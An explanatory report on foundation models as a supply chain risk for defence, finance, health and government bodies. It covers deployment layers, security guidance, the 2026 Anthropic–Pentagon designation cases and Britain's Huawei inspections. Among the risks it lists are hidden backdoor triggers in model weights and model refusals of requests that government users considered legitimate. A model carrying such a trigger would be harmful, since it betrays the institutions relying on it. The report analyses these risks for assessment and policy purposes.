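# What makes a foundation model a supply chain risk for critical institutions

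## Foundation models, the institutions that depend on them, and who controls what

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. The best known are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) coined the term. One of its examples was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (numbers set during training), which performed passably on many tasks it had not been explicitly trained to do. The paper also described the characteristics of such models as "in general poorly understood". A later survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), keeps the 2021 definition and breaks it into three features: broad data, self-supervision (the model learns by predicting missing pieces of raw data, without human labels)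 and adaptability. Adaptability matters most here because it lets thousands of organisations use the same product in roles its makers never had in mind.

Few organisations can afford to train such a model, so most critical institutions depend on a provider, the company that trains a model and supplies it, either directly or through a cloud company or contractor. Critical institutions are bodies whose failure would seriously harm the public, such as defence ministries, banks, hospitals, grid operators and government agencies. Depending on a provider exposes them to supply chain risk, which is the risk of harm that reaches an institution through its suppliers or their products. US statutes define the term more narrowly, and their definitions differ.

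Governments developed these rules with products such as telecom equipment and security software in mind. In 2026 the US Department of Defense applied them to Anthropic, the American provider of Claude, and designated the company a supply chain risk. The two had disagreed over Anthropic's terms, which bar the use of Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that by late April 2026 one federal court had declined to pause the designation, while a judge in a parallel case had granted Anthropic's request.

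### How much institutions already depend on outside models

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and later added versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Fortune (2026) put the platform's users at 1.7 million, in a workforce of about 3 million service members and civilians. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that all three products are modified versions of the public ones. The Gemini version may handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The user count is better evidence of how widely the platform is used than of how much the military depends on it, since many users may only draft emails. Anthropic's chief executive described heavier reliance on his company's model. In *Statement from Dario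 Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that national security agencies used Claude for "mission-critical applications" such as intelligence analysis. Amodei has an interest in presenting Claude as important, but the Pentagon had little reason to fight over a product it could easily do without.

The best measure of dependence comes from British finance. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026) presents the fourth survey of AI in the sector by its regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that third parties supply 53% of the AI systems that firms rate as most important. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news item based on a Financial Times report, gives further results. Only 24%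 of firms claimed a deep understanding of these outside systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances about security. Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. About 100 firms completed the survey, and their self-reported answers cover AI of every kind, not only foundation models. Although 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, only 2% gave them much autonomy, so for now a person can usually intervene before a model causes damage.

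Physicians use AI for work ranging from clerical tasks to clinical judgement. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians early in the year for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Over 80% used AI at work, double the share in 2023, mostly for documentation and summaries. In November, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* on another survey, in which many physicians also used AI to make clinical decisions.

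US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), so the total overstates how much agencies currently rely on AI.

### The layers of a working service

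The "model" an institution uses consists of several layers, and different companies may control different ones. Suppose a nurse types a question into a hospital's assistant. The question goes to the serving software, which loads the model, queues requests and returns answers. This software first adds the system instructions, a standing text that sets the model's role and what it should avoid. A filter, often a smaller separate model, may check the combined text and block it. The software then runs the text through the weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how the model responds. This takes specialised hardware, usually in a data centre. A second filter may check the answer before the nurse sees it. The terms of use cover the whole service, setting out what the hospital may do with it and on what conditions the provider will keep supplying it.

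Each layer can change while the others stay the same. A provider can leave the weights unchanged and still alter what the nurse reads by rewriting the instructions, tightening a filter or changing the serving software.

The terms of access can stop a request even when the weights, software and hardware all work. *Data retention*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes such a case on Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many providers. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to three recent models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, so AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may read them. If a customer has set its account to keep nothing, Bedrock blocks requests to these models and returns an error. Some customers can get an exemption, which AWS and the provider decide on together.

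### Four ways to obtain a model

In the simplest arrangement, the institution uses a hosted model over a network, and the model runs on servers the provider controls. The provider controls every layer except the institution's own instructions and settings.

An institution can instead use a model through its cloud company's service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the provider delivers the model to AWS, which copies it into accounts that its Bedrock team owns and operates. Providers can't access those accounts, so they can't see the logs, prompts or answers. The copy is in AWS's accounts, not the customer's, although people often describe this as running the model "in the customer's cloud". The institution therefore has to trust the cloud company instead of the provider.

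In an isolated deployment, the copy runs in an environment that the provider cannot reach, such as a classified network. The fullest public description comes from the Claude litigation. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes a court filing in which an Anthropic executive named Ramasamy wrote that company staff cannot log into a Pentagon system to modify or disable a model during an operation, and cannot see what military users type. According to the filing, they can supply updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider. Axios reported that Anthropic also told the appeals court that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. These are a litigant's statements on a contested point, but they are consistent with AWS's description of its commercial service, where the provider is also locked out. They concern the copy already running,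 and a provider with no "kill switch" can still decline to supply the next version.

Lastly, an institution can download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and run, and operate it on its own machines.

| Form of deployment | Who can see the prompts | Who can change the behaviour | Who can stop the service | Who can inspect the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the provider | The institution and, within the contract's limits, the provider | The provider, at every layer; the institution through its own instructions and settings | The provider | The provider |
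| Customer's cloud area | The institution and, under some settings, the cloud company | The cloud company, by installing what the provider delivers; the institution through its own instructions | The cloud company; the provider by withdrawing permission | The provider; the cloud company holds a copy |
| Isolated deployment | The institution and whoever operates the environment for it | The institution and its operator, who accept or reject each update | The institution and its operator; the provider can withhold new versions, support or permission | The provider; the operator holds a copy, and the contract settles who may examine it |
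| Open weights on own machines | The institution | The institution | The institution; a licence may still limit use | Anyone |

These are typical cases, and a contract can change any of them. For instance, an institution that runs open weights on rented servers still depends on a cloud company.

Further down the table, the institution has more control and does more of the work of testing, patching and guarding the system. The last column changes least. Isolation stops a provider from altering a model in use, but it doesn't remove anything that was already in the weights when they arrived. Even with open weights, an institution can inspect billions of numbers and still know little about what the model will do.

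### How supply chain security assesses a component

*Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022) sets out security specialists' general method for assessing how much risk a given institution runs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes it as Special Publication 800-161 Revision 1. It is written for federal agencies, and private bodies may adopt it voluntarily. It applies to national security systems only if the officials responsible for them approve. The method starts from the problem that buyers often cannot see how a supplier develops or delivers its technology, and that they see and control less with each further step down the chain.

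Assessors begin with criticality, which is how much harm follows if a component fails or misbehaves. They identify the processes that would impair the institution's mission if disrupted or corrupted, then trace which systems, components and suppliers those processes need. They start here so that they can limit the rest of the assessment to those systems, components and suppliers.

The next step is to identify threats and vulnerabilities, in either order and usually over several rounds. A threat is a possible source of harm. Boyens and colleagues include hostile acts, human error, equipment failure and disasters, as well as a key supplier going out of business and legal complications that cut off a product. Under this method, a supplier can therefore be a source of risk without being hostile. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat could exploit or trigger. It may lie in the product, the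 supply chain or the buyer's own procedures, and heavy reliance on one supplier counts as a vulnerability.

Assessors then estimate likelihood, preferably over a stated period such as a year. For a hostile act, they consider the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets. For other threats, they use historical data and expert judgement, which is difficult for foundation models because they have only a short history in critical work. Impact is how losing the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system would affect the institution, individuals or the nation. The institution then compares the estimated risk with the risk it has decided to tolerate. In one of the sample statements, the institution accepts at most a 5% probability that a service provider's downtime will cause disruptions to exceed the contractual limit by more than 10%.

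How much harm a model's errors can do depends heavily on what an institution uses it for. In a hypothetical example, two hospitals use the same hosted model, one to draft internal memos and the other to sort patients arriving at the emergency department by urgency. After the provider installs an update, one answer in 500 contains a serious mistake.

Both hospitals face the same threat with the same likelihood, because they receive the same update at the same time. The first hospital produces 500 memos a day, and about one a day goes wrong. The memo's author usually notices, and if not, a colleague writes back to ask. The second hospital sorts 250 patients a day, so about every other day a patient joins the wrong queue. If nurses follow the model's ranking without checking it, some of those patients will wait too long for urgent care. If a nurse reassesses everyone and catches nine mistakes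 in ten, only about one patient every twenty days will remain in the wrong queue. The hospital can therefore reduce its vulnerability without any change to the model or the provider.

A regulator who asked only whether the model was safe would give both hospitals the same answer. How critical the model is to each hospital can also change over time. Staff at the first hospital may start using the memo tool for discharge letters, which would make the model more critical even though the hospital had bought nothing new. Boyens and colleagues advise reviewing the criticality analysis at least once a year, which may not be often enough for a tool that people put to new uses every week.

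### What eight countries' cyber agencies advise

NIST's method covers components of any kind. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber security agency, first published more specific guidance on AI supply chains and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The joint text, which NCSC-NZ publishes in New Zealand as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, divides the supply chain into five components.

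- For data, the agencies warn of poor quality, deliberate poisoning and leaks of training material. They recommend trusted sources, and quarantine and testing before use.
- For models, the dangers include malicious code packed into model files and hidden triggers in the weights. Buyers should choose file formats that cannot execute code, check digital signatures, test performance at the start and periodically afterwards, and monitor inputs and outputs.
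- For software, they advise malware scanning, prompt security patches and a bill of materials, which is a list of everything a product contains.
- For infrastructure and hardware, they recommend ordinary security practice, such as signed drivers and separate management networks.
- For third-party services, they advise buyers to assess vendors and to write security into contracts, for example through audit rights and limits on the use of customer data for training.

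The March version adds testing of model performance and quarantine of data, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's list of changes. The agencies acknowledge that some measures have limits. For example, a digital signature proves only that a file matches what its source published, not that the file was free of tampering before publication.

Many of the measures also depend on the buyer having the model file. A bank that uses a hosted model cannot check the signature on the model's weights or scan them for malware. The agencies recommend keeping a register of approved model versions and testing each new version before use. This works only if the buyer decides when to change versions, or can at least keep the service on one named version, known as version pinning.

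The guidance addresses hidden backdoors directly but does not mention refusals. It discusses drift only under performance testing, where the agencies note that unexpected results can indicate poisoning or drift, especially in models that keep learning or have been fine-tuned. It covers the loss of a provider only with the phrase "continuity requirements" in a list of possible contract terms. The agencies also note, without elaborating, that control over a supplier can affect a model's performance or bias, and that this control may change over time.

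Their emphasis is understandable. They wrote for security staff, and mostly about what a "malicious actor" might exploit. A provider that declines a request, or leaves a market, has attacked nobody. But the patient in the wrong queue is no better off for that, and NIST's broader list of threats already includes supplier failure and legal obstacles. An assessment of a foundation model therefore has to cover five sources of risk:

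- A backdoor is behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a model and that appears only when a particular input or condition, the trigger, is present.
- A refusal occurs when a model or its filters decline a request that the institution considers legitimate, and a use restriction in the contract can rule out the same work even where the model would comply.
- A remote update is a change that the provider makes to the weights, instructions, filters or serving software of a model in use.
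- Behaviour drift is a change over time in how a nominally unchanged model or service responds to the same inputs.
- Provider exit is the loss of supply, support or permission to use a model, whoever causes it.

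## What counts as a supply chain risk, and whether the supplier must be hostile

Under NIST's guidance, all five count as supply chain risks, whatever the supplier's motives. The US statutes that let officials exclude a supplier are narrower. Each describes a person doing something to a product or system, and much of the litigation over Claude depended on whether that person must intend harm. A provider that openly forbids certain uses of its model may mean its customer no harm, but the customer may still lack a function when it needs it.

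### Three definitions

NIST defines supply chain risk broadly, as harm that reaches a buyer through its suppliers or their products. The definition doesn't require anyone to act, so a flood that closes a data centre qualifies. Identifying a risk carries no penalty, and the institution can accept the risk, reduce it or buy elsewhere.

The narrower of the two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. Congress enacted it after a foreign intelligence service compromised classified military networks with malware on a USB drive, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The statute defines the risk as the possibility that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" it, in order to surveil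 it or to deny, disrupt or degrade its function (quoted in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying the law were aimed at foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

The broader statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, gives the heads of federal agencies a similar power over information technology products. Congress passed it as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, amid worry about Huawei's equipment and Kaspersky's software. Under the statute, the risk is that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it, so as to surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise manipulate" its function, use or operation. This wording appears in *Anthropic PBC v.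 United States Department of War* (2026), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

| Element | NIST guidance | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | Anyone or anything, including error, disaster and business failure | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Act | None required | Sabotage, malicious insertion of a function, or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious insertion of a function, extraction of data, or other manipulation |
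| Target | Any supplier, product or service the institution relies on | A national security system | A covered information technology product |
| Effect | Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | Surveillance, or denial, disruption or degradation of the system's function | Surveillance, or denial, disruption or other manipulation of the product's function or data |
| Response | The institution's own choice | Exclusion from national security systems | Exclusion from an agency's contracts and subcontracts |
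| Safeguards | None needed, since the finding binds nobody | Written finding that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available; explanation to Congress | The same written finding; notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which can come afterwards in urgent cases |

Both statutes cover the denial of a function, so they differ mainly in who denies it and how. Both lists of acts end in a catch-all, "otherwise subvert" in one and "otherwise manipulate" in the other. Courts often interpret a catch-all in light of the words before it, and next to "sabotage" even "manipulate" suggests bad intent. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts, which may mean that it required malice only for that act.

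Congress required challenges under § 4713 to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, while district courts hear challenges under § 3252. Anthropic therefore had to litigate the same dispute in two courts.

### The dispute over Claude

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, under looser terms than Anthropic's commercial ones. The terms allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For some time the Pentagon saw no security problem in these two restrictions. While they were in place, its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth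 up to $200 million.

That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for a new term that would let it and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. In emails to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI had made things possible that existing law did not address. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

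Meanwhile an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report that quotes the court's opinion at length. Press reports that Anthropic put into the record named the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The question made Michael worry that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to the use. Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive was asking about Claude's abilities, the law or the morality of the operation. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the operation.

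On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the new term. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the designation, and that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors.

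The official reasons are in a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, that the model might drift as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box" with possible hidden biases or backdoors. His conclusion, however, mostly concerned Anthropic's conduct. As he described it, a manageable negotiation had become an unacceptable threat by stages:

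- Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law.
- It asked for an approval role in operational decisions. Michael later traced this to a meeting on 4 December at which, he said, Anthropic told officials that they would have to call the company in real time to request an exception.
- It grew hostile in the press while private talks continued.
- Its leadership questioned a use that, by Michael's own account, the existing terms clearly permitted.

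Hegseth made the formal determination under both statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic filed both its cases on 9 March. Later that month, Lin temporarily blocked the measures. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to temporarily block the § 4713 designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military procurement during a war.

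### Judge Lin's ruling under § 3252

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, and that arguing openly about contract terms is neither. The government's lawyers argued that a company this hostile might turn to sabotage if it didn't get its way. Lin found no articulable basis for that prediction, even with maximum deference to the Pentagon. The government's only evidence was stubborn bargaining, public criticism and one question from one employee.

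Lin also relied on the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which meant its case rested on distrust of this particular company. If distrust were enough, she reasoned, the Secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found arrogant or difficult, and the statute would place no limit on his power. The Pentagon could still buy its AI from another company.

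Lin also found fault with the procedure. The Secretary must find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and tell Congress which ones he considered. In his letters, Hegseth stated the conclusion but discussed no alternatives. The government argued in court that ending its own contracts would still leave Anthropic in the supply chain as a subcontractor. That is a reasonable worry, but Michael had not mentioned it in his memorandum, and Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with it. On the constitutional claims, she held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and denied it due process.

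### The D.C. Circuit's ruling under § 4713, and the dissent

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The result depended on the meaning of two verbs, as explained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. A person can do both openly and with good motives. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

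According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The parties had discussed one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The query about the overseas operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch" for models already in use. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes every new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones indefinitely.

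Lin had found that the two disputed restrictions were purely contractual for Pentagon work, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The majority gave more weight to what Anthropic trains into Claude and might train into later versions. Both descriptions can be accurate, because one concerns the model the Pentagon already had and the other its future supply.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the definition. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded from these terms and the legislative history that Congress meant deceptive, intentionally subversive acts. Under the majority's reading, she objected, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce its restrictions is certain to "manipulate" the product, so it is no longer merely a risk. She added that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's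 demands or face the same label. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Both readings of the statute have problems. The majority's definition is very wide, because every software company designs its product to control how it functions. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. Henderson has to explain why Congress replaced "adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate" in the later law. One possible explanation is that Congress wanted to cover people such as a criminal gang or a bribed engineer, who may not be adversaries of the United States in the military sense but can still tamper with a product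 in secret. Congress could have done this without meaning to reach a company that states its terms in a contract. The change of wording is therefore good evidence that the supplier need not be a foreign enemy, but weaker evidence that deceit is irrelevant.

### How far the two rulings conflict

The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in § 3252. The two results are compatible as far as the definitions go.

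The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. Lin also held that, because the government had shown no real urgency, it had to give notice before designating a domestic company. The D.C. Circuit accepted notice afterwards, and treated any breach of the statute's notice rule as harmless because Anthropic had since put its case to Hegseth and lost. Some of this disagreement reflects different views of the judges' role. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and Rao had asked in May whether the court could second-guess Hegseth.

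On 13 October Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out its four arguments:

- The majority's rule gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, with no need for evidence of hostility.
- Hegseth skipped the required notice on the strength of one conclusory sentence about urgency.
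- An American company received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do.
- Hegseth's public remarks about Anthropic's "ideology" are evidence of retaliation.

Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, was among those who urged the full court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. Morse expects this because the D.C. Circuit has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The § 4713 designation stands in the meantime.

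### Is an openly restrictive provider a supply chain risk?

The courts had to interpret particular words. An institution that is choosing a model faces a more general question, which is whether a provider's open restrictions make it a supply chain risk in substance. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. **Dependence.** The institution relies on the model for important work.
2. **Power.** The provider can shape or withhold what the model does.
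3. **Declared unwillingness.** The provider has said that it will not support some uses that the institution considers legitimate.
4. **Harm.** Losing those uses at a bad moment could do serious damage.

In NIST's terms these amount to a threat, a vulnerability and an impact. The provider's motives do not come into it.

A buyer that depends on a provider is exposed until it finishes moving to another, even if it chose that dependence and can end it. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and Amodei had offered to help with the move, yet the Pentagon gave its own staff 180 days to remove Claude. This delay also makes Hegseth's two threats look less contradictory than Lin thought. She took the mention of the Defense Production Act as a sign that he did not really regard Anthropic as dangerous, but a buyer can reasonably worry most about a supplier that it cannot quickly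 replace. That worry supports an orderly change of supplier, though it fits poorly with the claim that the matter was too urgent to hear Anthropic first.

On the question of power, Anthropic answered that it cannot access installed models and that the Pentagon can turn down new ones. Katsas replied at the hearing that the AI of three months from now will be "totally different from the AI of today". A customer that can only accept or reject each version does not control what is offered, and it falls behind if it keeps rejecting new versions. This seems right to me about future supply, but it does little to support Michael's most alarming charge, that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a battle.

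When a supplier declares in advance which uses it won't allow, a buyer can plan around the restriction, which it can't do with the hidden trigger of a supply chain attack. If a grid operator's contract forbids it to let a model open or close circuits without human approval, for example, the operator knows this from the first day and can keep staff on shift. But such planning works only while both sides agree on what the restriction covers. People dispute exactly what counts as "mass surveillance" or "autonomous", and a disagreement may surface when there is no time to settle it. The query about the Venezuelan operation shows how that could happen, even though Anthropic later confirmed that it had no objection. A buyer can reduce the problem by defining the terms closely in advance, which Amodei and Michael were still trying to do on the day the notice arrived.

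A restriction may prevent more harm than it causes. Anthropic's stated reason for refusing autonomous warfare was that Claude would make grave mistakes, and a commander gains nothing from a weapon that picks the wrong target. The best reply is that officials who answer to the public should decide which risks to run in war, even if they sometimes decide badly. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". His institute filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic could accept all of this, and Amodei did write that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It would add that officials can exercise their authority by buying a different product, and that this authority doesn't oblige a company to sell them this one.

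The argument also seems to cover every provider, since they all publish usage policies, train limits into their models and decide what goes into the next version. Defenders of the designation can answer that only Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon thought essential. Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised such concerns. But this difference is a disagreement with the buyer, and it could change with the next contract. A rival that objected to some future demand would become a supply chain risk with no change to its model. Henderson makes this point about Anthropic's replacement.

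A defender could instead accept that every provider is a supply chain risk to some degree. This is consistent with NIST's definition, and institutions rank their risks by criticality and live with most of them. But when the same label permits a ban, officials need a way to tell a supplier they may exclude from one that is merely inconvenient. Under § 3252, that distinction depends largely on the word "adversary". On the majority's reading of § 4713, it depends on the rule that exclusion must be necessary and less intrusive measures unavailable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, which supported Anthropic, argued that the 2018 Act favours mitigation over outright bans. The majority nevertheless let Hegseth make what it called "a clean break", and did not require him to examine each contractor's uses of Claude. If the definition is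 wide and the test of necessity is lenient, little stops an official from excluding a supplier to win a contract dispute.

An institution assessing its own exposure can therefore accept the argument and consider motive only where it changes the likelihood of harm. The four premises give an official good reason to negotiate, find a second supplier or stop buying, but they do not establish that the official must also bar contractors from using the product.

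### Five cases under the three definitions

The definitions differ most when nobody intends harm. The courts in this dispute have ruled only on the open licence limit, so the other entries below are based on the statutory wording rather than a ruling.

| Case | NIST guidance | § 3252 | § 4713, majority's reading | § 4713, Henderson's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone plants a hidden trigger in a model | Yes | Yes, if an adversary planted it | Yes | Yes |
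| A provider's licence openly forbids a use | Yes, if the institution needs that use | No | Yes, if the provider can also shape the model's behaviour | No |
| A provider's careless update breaks a function | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| A provider goes bankrupt | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
| A government orders an institution to stop using a product | Yes | No | Probably not | No |

A careless update is the hardest case to classify. A provider that ships an update certainly arranges and controls its product, and the majority reads "manipulate" to require no more than that. But the statute also requires the person to act "so as to" deny or disrupt a function. An accident falls outside the law if those words refer to purpose, but if they refer only to results, every serious software bug could be a ground for exclusion. The majority's holding that a good motive is no defence leaves open whether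 a supplier must at least intend the restriction.

A supplier that runs out of money is not manipulating anything. A liquidator who switched off a hosted model would come closer to manipulation, because that is a deliberate act that denies a function. Even then, excluding a supplier that has already gone out of business would be pointless. The customer needs a replacement, or a copy of the model that it can keep running.

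A government order to stop using a product does not change the product's design or operation, and US courts usually presume that the word "person" in a statute excludes the government. Both statutes treat such an order as the remedy for a supply chain risk, but the order also takes the product away from offices that have built their work around it. Federal agencies using Claude on 27 February 2026 lost it through a presidential instruction, although the model still worked as it had the day before.

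## Why Huawei equipment and Kaspersky antivirus were excluded

Congress passed § 4713 amid worry about Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone and broadband network equipment, and Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Governments that excluded them considered how much access the product had to customers' systems, what the supplier's home state could force it to do, how well the supplier built the product, and whether customers could get a substitute. Britain's published evidence against Huawei was mostly about poor engineering, while the American case against Kaspersky was based on the software's access to customers' systems and on Russian law.

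### Britain's ten years of inspection

Britain inspected Huawei's products for almost ten years before it decided to remove them from its 5G networks. In November 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. Huawei owned the centre, but the centre's staff, who numbered 38 at the end of 2018, needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They studied Huawei's source code and reported flaws to the company, the network operators and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). An Oversight Board, chaired by the NCSC's chief executive with a Huawei executive as deputy, reported every year to the National Security Adviser. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

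In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board accepted that the arrangements had sufficiently mitigated the risks to national security. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers the year to early 2018, gave "only limited assurance". The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) repeated the phrase, and in it the NCSC explained why. The NCSC understood the defects in the installed equipment fairly well, so it could tell Huawei what to fix in an emergency. But it had seen no credible plan for improving the way Huawei wrote software, and it expected to find new problems in any product the centre had not yet examined.

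The centre evaluated 39 products in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. Many were elementary, such as default passwords. Some remained in newer versions after the centre had reported them. An attacker with enough access might have used them to read traffic or disable part of a network. The NCSC considered these problems a matter of "basic engineering competence" and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) highlighted that finding and claimed that the company's products were more stable and reliable than average.

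Chinese law still mattered to the risk, because a 2017 statute requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. But a state that wants to enter a foreign network hardly needs to order a backdoor if the equipment already contains hundreds of ordinary flaws, and criminals can use the same flaws.

### Matching the code to the network

The inspectors also could not be sure that the code they read was the code that British networks ran. Network equipment runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. If Huawei's engineers in China had compiled a different version of the source, deliberately or by mistake, the inspectors would have studied the wrong program. To rule this out, the centre wanted to compile the source itself and check that the result was equivalent to the binary Huawei shipped.

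Rebuilding software from its source code to check that it matches the installed version works only if the same source, tools and settings give the same result each time. Huawei's build process made that impractical. The HCSEC Oversight Board described build machines that still held leftovers from earlier jobs, tools that engineers had installed several times, and outdated tools that could turn the same input into different outputs. HCSEC could not easily recreate many of these conditions. By early 2019 Huawei had achieved a repeatable build for one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other versions that their networks did not have.

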